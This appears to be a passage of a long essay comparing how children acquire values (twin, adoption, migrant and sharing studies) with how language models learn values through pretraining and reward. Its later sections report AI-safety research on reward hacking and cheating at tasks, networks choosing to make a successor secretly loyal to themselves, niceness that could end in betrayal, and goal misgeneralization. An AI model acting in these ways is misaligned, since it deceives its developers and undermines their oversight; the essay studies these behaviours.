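Religiousness was among the more genetic attitudes, even though children often have the same religion as their parents. Both can be true because someone can be very religious in any religion. Genes might influence how strictly the girl in our example keeps her family's food laws without influencing whether those laws forbid pork or beef.

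Swedish data also suggest that adoptive parents have lasting effects. *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* reports that adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to those whose biological mothers didn't vote. *It Runs in the Family*, a study of which adoptees stood for political office, also found that the adoptive family had a strong effect. The paper notes that this is hard to reconcile with twin studies, which usually find that the shared environment explains almost none of the variation in such behaviour.

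Part of the conflict may come from the way the two designs express their results. Suppose the correlation between adoptive parents and their children is 0.2 for some attitude. Parents with strong views would then make a noticeable difference, but this would explain only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance, which a twin study could easily fail to distinguish from zero. Parents could therefore have some influence even when a twin study finds that shared environment explains little.

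The effect of the shared environment also depends on the trait. *Missing compared to what?* quotes an early summary of twin research that found "no trace" of an effect on personality. For authoritarianism, the studies that Kandler and colleagues review attribute 10% to 30% of the variation to the shared environment. Miller's general finding about families is therefore weaker for political attitudes than for traits like extraversion.

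### How genes can influence a value without encoding it

Pope and Turner were surprised that Miller thought they were blank-slate theorists. Their argument about what genes can specify is about how genes influence values, and Pope thought it probably ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

Turner compared values with mathematical ability, which is partly heritable even though our ancestors faced little evolutionary pressure to do algebra. Genes might affect mathematical ability by changing how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons are initially connected. Turner expected similar explanations for heritable biases.

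The learning rule from the sausage example shows how this could work. After three hugs, a child with a learning rate of 0.1 values declining the sausage at 0.271, while a child with a learning rate of 0.3 values it at 0.657. If genes determine the learning rate, identical twins will be more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value refusing pork. Refusing pork will then appear heritable in a twin study, even though no gene contains anything about pork. If her family had rewarded her for refusing beef instead, the faster learner would have become more strongly opposed to beef than the slower one.

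Genes could also change how strong a reward is. Someone whose genes make approval especially pleasant may keep her community's rules more strictly, whatever those rules are. Genes can even influence behavior through physical traits. A reader of Miller's essay pointed out that playing basketball is probably quite heritable, mainly because height is.

Miller also cited studies that found genetic influences throughout the cortex, including on the connections between regions and the insulation of nerve fibres. Turner answered that such influences don't conflict with learning from scratch, because they needn't extend to the circuitry for recognising a dog or deciding how boldly to flirt.

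These replies show that heritable values don't refute shard theory, but they also make the theory harder to test with twins, because it now fits almost any level of heritability. To find out whether genes specify the content of a value, researchers would need to test whether the same genes favour the same value in very different societies. Studies of twins raised apart can't show this if the twins grew up in much the same culture.

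### Two villages

Miller described the shared family environment as including experiences common to children in the same household and culture. A reader objected that twin studies nearly always take place within a single culture. A norm that everyone in a study grew up with can't explain why they differ, however much it influenced them all.

Suppose researchers measure how strictly people keep a food law, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 20 in one village and 80 in another of the same size. Within each village, the variance is 100 and the heritability is 0.5. The villages don't differ in any gene that affects the score.

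The average across both villages is 50, so each village's mean is 30 points from it. The variance between villages is therefore 30², or 900. Adding the 100 within villages gives a total of 1,000:

| Source of the differences | Variance | Share within one village | Share across both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Individual experience | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Which village one grew up in | 900 | – | 90% |

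A twin study in either village would correctly find that genes explain half of the differences there, but it would find no effect of the villages. If researchers instead recruited twins from both villages, the correlation would be 0.95 for identical twins and 0.925 for fraternal twins. The formulas would then give a heritability of 0.05 and a shared environment of 0.90, because both twins in a pair always grow up in the same village. The genes and norms would be the same in both studies, so the estimates would differ only because of who was sampled.

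The example is deliberately extreme. If the village averages were 45 and 55, the variance between villages would be 25, and genes would explain 40% of the differences overall. A twin study in one society misses more when societies differ more, but it can't measure how much they differ.

Twin studies also can't detect genetic influences that everyone shares. If nearly all people are born with circuitry that makes them respond to a crying baby, that circuitry won't produce differences between them, just as genes for two feet don't. Fondness for children is one of the values Pope and Turner explain best because they can attribute it to such shared circuitry, which is also why twin studies reveal especially little about it.

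Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, add that heritability changes as culture changes. In their skin cancer example, where the sun is strong and nobody has sunscreen, people with genes for pale skin should get skin cancer much more often than others. Once everyone uses sunscreen, the same genes should make less difference, so heritability should fall. Tanning salons might raise it again. Skin cancer therefore has no single heritability, and an estimate from one society doesn't carry over to another.

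Norms could hide the effects of genetic differences, much as sunscreen hides differences in how easily people burn. If a village punishes everyone who eats pork, people will avoid it whether or not they are easily disgusted. If the punishment stops, perhaps only those who dislike the idea of eating pork will keep avoiding it, and genes that influence disgust will seem more important. Weaker enforcement could also partly explain the growing genetic influence that Hatemi and colleagues found, since young adults who leave home escape some of their parents' rules.

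### Migrants and their children

By studying migrant families, researchers can compare people with similar ancestry who grew up in different societies. Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain (2016), in *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?*, studied 286 residents of East London. Of these, 108 had grown up in Bangladesh and moved to Britain after the age of 14, 79 had grown up in Britain with parents from Bangladesh, and 99 had British-born parents.

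Everyone filled in the same booklet. It asked, for instance, how far they agreed with statements about loyalty to a group, and how close they felt to the most important person in their life. They also read about real events, such as the sprinter Ben Johnson's use of steroids, and rated explanations based on the person's character or circumstances. These were the average scores on four of the scales, each of which had a maximum of 7:

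| Measure | Grew up in Bangladesh | Grew up in Britain, Bangladeshi parents | British-born parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 |
| Closeness to the most important person | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 |
| Explaining behaviour by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 |
| Individualism | 5.25 | 5.13 | 4.98 |

The closeness scores include the change that Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain (2018) made in *Correction*, since the original table had swapped two of them.

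The first generation differed from the locals by 0.84 points on collectivism, and the second generation had closed 0.36 points of that gap, or about 43%. They had closed about 37% of the gap in explaining behaviour by circumstances, but only 12% of the gap in closeness. The differences in individualism were too small to be sure of, and if anything the migrants were more individualistic than the locals. Three other tests, which measured how people rate themselves, group objects and draw landscapes, showed no clear differences between the groups.

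Such a shift counts against a direct genetic explanation of the differences in collectivism, because genes can't change that much in one generation. People also don't seem to simply take on the values of wherever they live, since many of the first generation had spent decades in Britain and still scored higher on collectivism than their neighbours. First-generation migrants who had moved at an older age scored higher still, which suggests that growing up somewhere matters more than living there later.

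Mesoudi and colleagues also compared statistical models to work out whom people had learned from. Collectivism was higher in people who were more religious and in those who saw more of their relatives, which suggests that families helped maintain it. The best model of individualism instead included factors such as education and the use of British newspapers, television and the internet. But the study didn't match children with their own parents. The second generation was also more educated than the first and 13 years younger on average, so the two groups differed in more than where they grew up.

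Based on the numbers for collectivism, group membership would explain about 28% of the differences among first-generation migrants and locals if the two groups were the same size. This is much less than the 90% in the village example, but a study within either group would miss all of it.

The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) used a similar idea in *Culture*, a study of women born in the United States to immigrant parents. How much women worked in the family's country of origin in 1950, and how many children they typically had there, both helped predict how much the daughters worked and how many children they had in 1970. Wages or childcare in the country of origin couldn't directly explain the daughters' choices, since they all lived under American laws and in the American economy, but their parents' beliefs about women's work and family size could.

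This tests values more directly than a questionnaire does, because having another child demands a lot of parents. But national averages are a rough guide to what particular parents believed, and families from different countries may have differed in wealth, education or where they settled. Researchers must rule out these differences before attributing the results to culture.

### When children start to share like the adults around them

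If culture determines part of what people value, children in different societies should start out fairly similar and become more different as they learn. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (Bailey House and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, which included foragers, herders, small-scale farmers and city dwellers.

In one task, a child could give another person a treat without giving up anything herself. Children did this more often as they got older, with little difference between societies. In another task, being generous meant giving up something of her own. Children in all six societies became less generous in this task as they approached middle childhood, roughly the primary-school years. After that the societies diverged, as children began to behave more like the adults around them.

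Other studies also suggest that children usually don't start out sharing when it leaves them with less. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which children aged three and five from seven cultural groups could share six or seven pieces of food with the experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common choice was to keep everything. Self-interest declined with age in several groups but not all. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) reports that among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, older children shared food more often and gave away more of it.

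Comparing percentages from separate experiments is risky, however. In *Young dictators*, Indian children gave away about 32% of what they had and British children about 36%. Five-year-olds gave 43% in another study, and seven-year-olds gave less than 10% in a third. The type of reward may explain some of this variation, because stickers are more exciting to a five-year-old than to a teenager. House and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it used the same tasks in every society.

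In a later study of eight societies, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020), House and colleagues investigated what might cause the divergence. They asked adults what the right choice was, and these judgments predicted how adults in the same society shared. They also presented children with new norms about sharing. Children's responsiveness to these norms developed similarly in all eight societies, increasing in middle childhood, when their sharing also began to differ between societies.

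House and colleagues conclude that people everywhere develop a psychology for responding to norms, and that they behave differently because their norms differ. This fits Chudek and Henrich's theory well. It also fits Heyes's view that children build this ability through conversation, if children in all eight societies get enough conversation. The similar timing could come from brain maturation, but it could also come from social experience, because children of that age in many societies spend more time away from their parents and face higher expectations.

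Theories of copying also need to explain why three-year-olds enforce rules they have only just seen, yet children seem to need several more years before they follow their society's norms about sharing when it leaves them with less. They may first need more self-control, a better understanding of what others expect, or more experiences of feeling proud of sharing.

### Why population data can't identify the learning mechanism

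These studies give fairly good evidence that the society people grow up in influences what they value, and that genes influence how people within a society differ. But children in societies with different norms also get different rewards. In a village where adults admire generosity, a child sees more sharing, hears more talk about it and gets more smiles when she shares. She would probably become more generous whether she learned by copying, prediction or reinforcement.

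The conformist rule makes this problem exact. Suppose 60% of adults refuse pork, and every adult approves of children who do as he does and disapproves of those who don't. One child meets three adults and copies the majority. Her chance of refusing pork is the chance that at least two of the three refuse it:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Another child never copies anyone. She tries both refusing and eating pork in front of three adults, and keeps whichever earns more approval. Refusing earns more if at least two of the three refuse pork themselves, so her chance of refusing is also 0.648. Boyd and Richerson's rule gives the same number for the strongest possible conformist bias, D = 1. Villages made up of either kind of child would change in exactly the same way over the generations, so you couldn't tell them apart by surveying who refuses pork.

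Migrant studies don't show whether people acquire values through imitation or reward. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute some of the second generation's collectivism to their families, which identifies whom people learned from but not how. Someone who sees relatives every week has more people to imitate, but also more people to please. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* models migrants as conformists, but treats conformist learning only as a possible explanation of how they adapt. Children could produce the same pattern by gradually taking on British attitudes because their classmates liked them better that way.

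Better evidence would come from families in which adults reward one thing and do another. For example, some parents who drink heavily punish their children for drinking. It would favour copying if the children mostly did what their parents do, and reinforcement if they mostly did what earns approval. Researchers would have to study adoptive families, since parents who drink might also pass on genes that make drinking more pleasant. They would also need to record, over many years, what the children saw and heard and how people responded to them.

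## What each account predicts for networks trained by gradient descent

It is hard to separate what children see and hear from what earns them approval. Developers of language models can vary the two separately, because they choose which text they train a network on and, later, what to reward. They could train two networks on the same text with different rewards, or the reverse. What each account of human values predicts in these cases depends on how the two kinds of training change a network.

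### Two training formulas

In pretraining, a network goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and predicts the next one. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives as:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and Σ means the sum over the whole text. Suppose the text reads "we don't eat pork" and the network gave "pork" a probability of 20%. With natural logarithms, this word contributes 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to 0.69.

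When developers train by reward, the network writes its own answers and something scores them, such as a second network that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks the solution to a maths problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic update, called a policy gradient:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π is the network's current probability of giving that answer, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make the answer more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the answer scored than a typical one. The update makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

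Suppose the network writes four answers, and one receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, gives the successful answer an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all four receive 0, every advantage is 0 and the network learns nothing from them.

### Reward needs something to select

Prediction can teach a network to say something it would practically never have said, because the text supplies the right word. Reward can only strengthen what the network itself produces. To compare them directly, suppose we gave a network a reward of 1 whenever it guessed the next word correctly. It would guess "pork" with probability P, and only then learn from the reward, so:

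average push from reward = P × push from prediction

If P is 20%, learning from reward is five times weaker. If P is one in a million, it is a million times weaker.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network gives every possible answer some probability. But an answer with a one-in-a-million chance has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts, so in practice training may never reward it.

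Wu and colleagues also work out what reward does to answers that do turn up. They consider an idealised form of training in which the network gains from reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

new probability = old probability × e^(βR) ÷ Z

R is 1 for a rewarded answer and 0 for any other, β sets how strongly reward counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone asks a model to write a false insurance claim. Before any reward, it helps 90% of the time, refuses 7% of the time because the claim would cheat other customers, and refuses 3% of the time because the person might get caught. Developers reward every refusal equally. If e^β is 81, each refusal becomes nine times more likely:

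| Answer | Before reward | After reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 90% | 10% |
| Refuses because it cheats others | 7% | 63% |
| Refuses because of the risk of getting caught | 3% | 27% |

The model now refuses 90% of the time, but the two reasons still appear in the seven-to-three ratio set by pretraining. If it had been pretrained on more cynical text, the ratio might have been three to seven, and the same reward would have produced a model that refused just as often but mostly because it might get caught. The two models could behave very differently when someone asks for help with a fraud that nobody could detect. This assumes that the reasons a model gives in one case also guide its behavior in others, which isn't guaranteed.

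Real training doesn't preserve the ratios exactly, because it uses a limited number of answers and some may disappear by chance. Wu and colleagues found that reward usually made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but that more problems went from solvable to unsolvable than the reverse.

Reward can also extend a network's abilities somewhat. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), if a model can do each step of a solution and occasionally puts the steps together correctly, reward can teach it the combination. In Qu's tests, small models that could do every step didn't improve if they never produced a complete solution, but a few worked examples got them started. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reward adds new abilities only when pretraining hasn't covered the task heavily and the problems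 are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reward can widen the range of problems a network solves if developers apply it partway through pretraining.

These results concern mathematics and puzzles, but something similar should hold for values. A network trained on text about honesty and text about tax forms could learn to fill in tax forms honestly, even if no text described anyone doing so. Pretraining therefore limits which behaviours reward can reinforce at first, but reward can then move the network step by step to behaviour it almost never produced before.

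### Will the network want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a network trained by reward won't necessarily want reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press adjusts the robot's network to make similar actions more likely. The network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so it learns to pick up trash. Later it may learn that the button causes these adjustments. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that.

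One reply is that a robot might think "if I put this away, I'll get a reward" from the start, and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner asks why a robot working in a blue room would think this any more than "if I put this away, the wall will be blue".

Another reply is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for whatever always comes with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Mathematical proofs that some learners end up maximising reward assume that the learner keeps trying every action. A person who learned that way would eventually try every addictive drug, whereas real people can decide not to.

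Turner's argument fits shard theory's account of the baby who wants juice rather than the firing of her sugar circuit. But the policy-gradient formula makes actions more likely without singling out the computations that led to them. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and corrected this in November 2022. If a network could have reached the same action through several different computations, the formula alone doesn't determine which of them training will strengthen.

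The red object is a problem for Turner's account too, because if reward fits many possible goals equally well, something else must determine which one the network acquires. Turner suggests that networks learn most easily when they can build on concepts they already have. For example, an animal that runs away from wolves can quickly learn to run away from bears. In a language model, most of those concepts come from pretraining.

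Turner limited the argument to training methods like the policy gradient and said that starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument in ways the essay hadn't analysed. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring, so it is much more likely to generate the thought "what answer would get a high score?" than a robot that knows only about trash and cans. Reward could then strengthen that thought. Turner also thinks reward can become a weaker, secondary goal. The essay gives good reasons not to assume that reward will be the main goal, but it doesn't show that a language model will ignore reward.

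### A predictive model plus a little reinforcement

Pope draws the closest comparison between brains and language models. In the AXRP interview, Pope said that language models, like people, learn mostly by prediction and a little by reinforcement. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope argued that human values form by principles not very different from those of current deep learning.

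Developers mostly train a network to predict text first and reward it later, whereas a baby gets rewards from birth. Pope pointed to a training method closer to how the brain learns, in which developers label each passage of the pretraining text as showing good or bad behaviour. The network learns to write both kinds of passage, and developers add the label for good behaviour to its input when people use it.

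Pope thinks of reinforcement in much the same way, as sampling from the things a learner might do and keeping only those that bring reward. The formula for the insurance example gives exactly this result if reward is strong enough, since the model then produces only refusals, still in a seven-to-three ratio.

Pope also thinks the comparison could help with alignment. He wants AI systems to form values in the way people do, as far as possible, so that they might acquire parts of our values we have never managed to describe. He compares this to copying a painting without knowing what matters about it. A photograph matches the colours better than a painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. A painter who works as the original artist did will reproduce some of these without having to think of them. The plan depends on copying the parts of the process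 that matter. If people become kind partly because of inborn social rewards, training without those rewards might not produce kindness, however well it copied the rest.

### Rival predictions

If reward history dominates, a network's values should depend on what earned reward and in which situations, and the text it was trained on should mainly affect how quickly it learns. If transmitted content dominates, changing the text should change the network's values even when the rewards stay the same. Rewarding an act should also change the network's other behaviour in ways that depend on what the act means in that text.

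An account that combines shard theory and cultural evolution predicts that reward selects among patterns the network learned from text, and that the network also takes on whatever else the text associates with the selected pattern.

| What developers do | If reward history dominates | If transmitted content dominates | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give networks the same text but different rewards | Values follow the rewards | Values stay mostly the same | Values differ most in situations like the rewarded ones |
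| Give networks different text but the same rewards | Values end up mostly the same | Values follow the text | Both do what earned reward, but differ elsewhere |
| Reward an act in only one kind of situation | The value is strong there and weak elsewhere | The value appears wherever the text leads one to expect it | The value spreads to situations that the text connects with the rewarded one |
| Reward an act that has different meanings in different texts | The reward affects other behaviour in the same way | Other behaviour depends on the meaning | Other behaviour depends on the meaning, and changes more with more reward |
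| Reward an act that no text connects with anything else | The network learns it if it happens to do it | The reward has little lasting effect | The network can learn it, but it doesn't spread far |

The insurance example belongs in the fourth row. The developers reward the same refusals in both models, but refusing usually reflects care for others in one model's training text and caution in the other's. Only a pure reward account predicts that both models will treat an undetectable fraud the same way.

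Nobody in this debate fully holds either extreme view. Pope thinks current models get their values largely from their training data, and the 2022 version of shard theory already combined prediction with reward. But comparing the extremes makes it easier to say which one a result supports.

The second row is hard to test because two networks that have read different text will give different answers, so the same scoring rule will reward them for different things. A network that refuses fraud 10% of the time gets ten times as many rewards for refusing as one that refuses 1% of the time. The same problem arose with children in different villages, where local norms also changed the children's rewards. Unlike parents, developers can avoid this problem by collecting one set of good answers and training both networks on exactly those.

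### Does pretraining resemble the way children learn?

The predictions about text assume that reading about a behaviour makes a network more likely to produce it. This is true of pretraining, but Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that brains don't work this way. When a network sees that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" itself, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. When a person watches somebody speak, her brain learns to predict sounds and sights. To speak, it has to send commands to her own mouth, and there is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands.

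Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. In another of his examples, a person with no social drives sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns where to get ice cream and how long it takes, but joins the queue only if she already wanted some. Most of us would also feel some pull to join in or stay away depending on what we think of Ahmed, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social drives.

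Byrnes estimates that when a language model gives a skilful answer, about 99% of the explanation is that people would write something like it. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all the later training. In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and later training by only 300. The comparison can mislead when applied to values, because a factor of 300 is easily enough to turn a model that nearly always helps with fraud into one that usually refuses.

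Byrnes uses similar reasoning to explain why today's models mostly seem nice. People who behave nicely in ordinary text are seldom planning to betray someone, so a network trained on that text learns mostly sincere niceness. Human raters then reward nice answers, but they can't tell sincere niceness from niceness that would end in betrayal given the chance. Both therefore become more common, and the ratio between them stays about the same, like the two reasons for refusing in the insurance example.

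But Byrnes expects this to change as developers rely more on rewards for succeeding at tasks. These rewards favour whatever works, including cheating, and could gradually outweigh what the network learned from text. If so, the predictions about transmitted content should hold best for networks with little reinforcement, and those about reward history should become more accurate as reinforcement increases. He doesn't know whether careful reward design could prevent this.

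### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, doubts that imitation is important even in children. In a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children first learn by imitation, and Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He sees babies waving their hands and moving their eyes, though nobody shows them which muscles to use. A baby may want to make the sound her mother makes, but she has no example of the movements that produce it, so she has to find them by trial and error.

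Sutton also said that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He gave the example of squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school, and said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel answered with Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so young hunters have to begin by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

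They were partly talking about different things. Sutton is right that a child has to discover how to move her own mouth, which is also Byrnes's point. But once she can speak and use her hands, other people can show her what to say and do. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, children copied a useless step that chimpanzees skipped, so studying other animals can miss something important about human learning. Even if studying squirrels explained most of intelligence, it would explain little about values such as refusing pork. Imitation could be a small part of how people learn and still supply most of their moral values.

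Sutton thinks language models have no real goals, because predicting text doesn't change anything in the world and nothing in pretraining defines the right thing to say. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, Patel argued that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with each episode one token long. The formulas are similar, since both make a particular output more likely, but that output comes from the training text in pretraining and from the network itself in reinforcement learning. If the network would guess a word only once in a million tries, reward reinforces it a million times more weakly, on average, than pretraining does. This is why pretraining can introduce values that reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to produce.

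If Sutton is right about children, we can infer less about a language model's values from how people acquire theirs. His view doesn't affect the predictions in the table, which follow from how developers train networks.

### Many cultures at once

The girl who refuses pork grew up mostly among people who refuse it, but a language model trains on text by observant Muslims and Jews, Hindus who refuse beef, vegetarians and people who share bacon recipes. If the text gives no clue about the writer, and the writers of 60% of similar passages reject pork, the network minimizes its loss by giving rejection a probability of 60%. The average loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.98 at a probability of 90%.

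In Boyd and Richerson's terms, pretraining therefore copies without a conformist bias. People who use the network often add one by choosing a setting that favours likelier words, such as a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 60/40 split between two words becomes about 69/31. The strongest conformist bias in Boyd and Richerson's rule would raise the 60% to only 64.8%.

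Usually, though, the text does contain clues. A network that uses them can learn each community's rules and when to apply them, and it may write as convincingly for a butcher as for a rabbi. The prediction that values follow the text still holds, but separately for each context. Asking a model one question about pork, with no background, would tell us little about what it learned. The joint account adds the prediction that reward during post-training could determine which community the model resembles when nobody has specified one.

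### No hunger and no mother

A language model doesn't get hungry, and no inborn circuit makes a smile rewarding for it. It can write movingly about hunger because people have, but in Byrnes's view it has no equivalent of the social drives that make people want to fit in. The parts of shard theory that start from sugar, warmth or smiling faces therefore predict nothing about language models. The more general claim, that values depend on what was rewarded and in which situations, still applies if we replace these rewards with the ones developers choose.

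Less of the approval-based account carries over to networks. A human rater's score is a number in the policy-gradient formula, and nobody has shown that the network finds a high score pleasant, as a child finds a mother's hug. The network also can't lose respect for the rater, as the girl might for her family after a quarrel. If Byrnes is right, her refusal of pork would fade without real or imagined approval. A network keeps its dispositions because, once developers stop adjusting its parameters, nothing that happens in a conversation changes them. This is one of Sutton's complaints about language models. We should expect a network's values to fade only if further training works against them.

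### Text that nobody wrote for raising a network

Parents choose much of what they tell their children, and if cultural-evolution theorists are right, competition between groups has also favoured norms that help communities last. Internet text contains many of these norms because people who grew up with them wrote it, but they wrote it to sell things, win arguments or entertain each other. Byrnes notes that this text also includes plenty of fiction and raw data.

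How often a behaviour appears in text can differ a lot from how often people do it. Newspapers report thefts, but hardly anyone writes about walking past an unlocked bicycle without taking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learners inferred false norms because they happened not to see certain behaviour, and a network might make similar mistakes about behaviour people rarely write down. Changing the text should still change the network's values, but it may not learn the writers' values. For instance, novelists who want safe machines still write stories in which machines rebel, and a network may use those stories to predict how an AI system behaves.

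### Choosing whom to copy

People are selective about whom they copy, but pretraining updates a network in the same way on every passage, whoever wrote it. Prestige affects the network only indirectly, for example because admired people are quoted more often, so more of the training text is in their words. Developers do most of the selecting, by removing some text before pretraining and rewarding some answers afterwards.

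Prestige could have an effect later, however, because a network also learns from text whom people admire. Suppose developers write equal amounts of training text about two invented groups with different customs, and in the text people admire one group and despise the other. A child who heard these stories would probably want to be like the admired group. A network that has only been pretrained on this text should be able to imitate both groups about equally well. If developers then reward it only for kindness, which the text associates with the admired group, a pure reward account predicts that it will become kinder and otherwise stay the same. The joint account predicts that it will also start to favour that group's food and manners.

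## What experiments on language models have found

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun from reward, without ever reading human text. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and lava, and gets a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When researchers then put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

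During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the rewards fitted either goal. Turner's red object raised the same problem. An agent with the wrong goal can still look fairly successful. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, touched the moved coin in 59% of the test levels. But a baseline agent touched it in 55.5%, so the trained agent may mostly have run into the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

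The agent's goal depended on where it had received rewards, as shard theory would predict. When researchers scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, agents learned to go for coins anywhere in a level, according to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). A person would probably have needed only one level, because people know from other games what coins are for. Language models are also trained on text about games, which could help them work out what a reward is for.

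### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested how text about AI systems affects a network's choices. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter networks from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems facing important decisions to the ordinary text. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and showed AI systems behaving well for one network and badly for the other.

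The networks then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI system that is designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. This is how often each network chose the bad option:

| What the network read about AI | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
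|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The networks had not yet been trained with rewards, so these differences came from the text. Adding good examples helped much more than removing the discussion of AI. Many of the examples described a system that considered the bad option and rejected it, whereas a network trained on almost no text about AI had no such reasoning to learn from.

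Tice and colleagues then gave all four networks the same post-training, using about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Because the answers were fixed, the networks' different habits could not lead to different rewards. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the network that had read good examples still chose the bad option less often (9% of the time) than the one that had read ordinary text (34%).

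If only reward history mattered, identical post-training should have made the networks much more alike. The joint account fits better because it allows them to keep differing where post-training hasn't taught them what to do. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about things like deception and seeking power. Post-training that targeted deception might have reduced the difference more.

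After post-training, the network previously trained on extra examples of bad behaviour chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. This fits neither the joint account nor the idea that networks simply adopt the behaviour in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a network out of behaviour it has already learned well. They trained each network only once, and choosing between two options is much simpler than doing a job.

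In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. After pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason, using supervised examples and rewards for solving problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. None had safety training.

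On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tasks where the model could secretly break rules or cheat at programming, the three versions had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the model more aware of how an AI system can go wrong.

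This is what Byrnes would expect if reinforcement gradually outweighs what a network learned from text. But OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining and used about 340 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion. Tice and colleagues also got good results from about 500 million tokens late in training, but with a less capable model and no reasoning training. So text about AI clearly affects how a model answers similar questions, but there is much less evidence that it affects what a capable model does when carrying out tasks.

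### When a model's opinions form

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers using the same objective as pretraining. They then use preference training, in which the model learns from people's or other models' judgements about which answers are better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated when a model's stated opinions form during this process. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, pausing regularly to ask them 550 questions about topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

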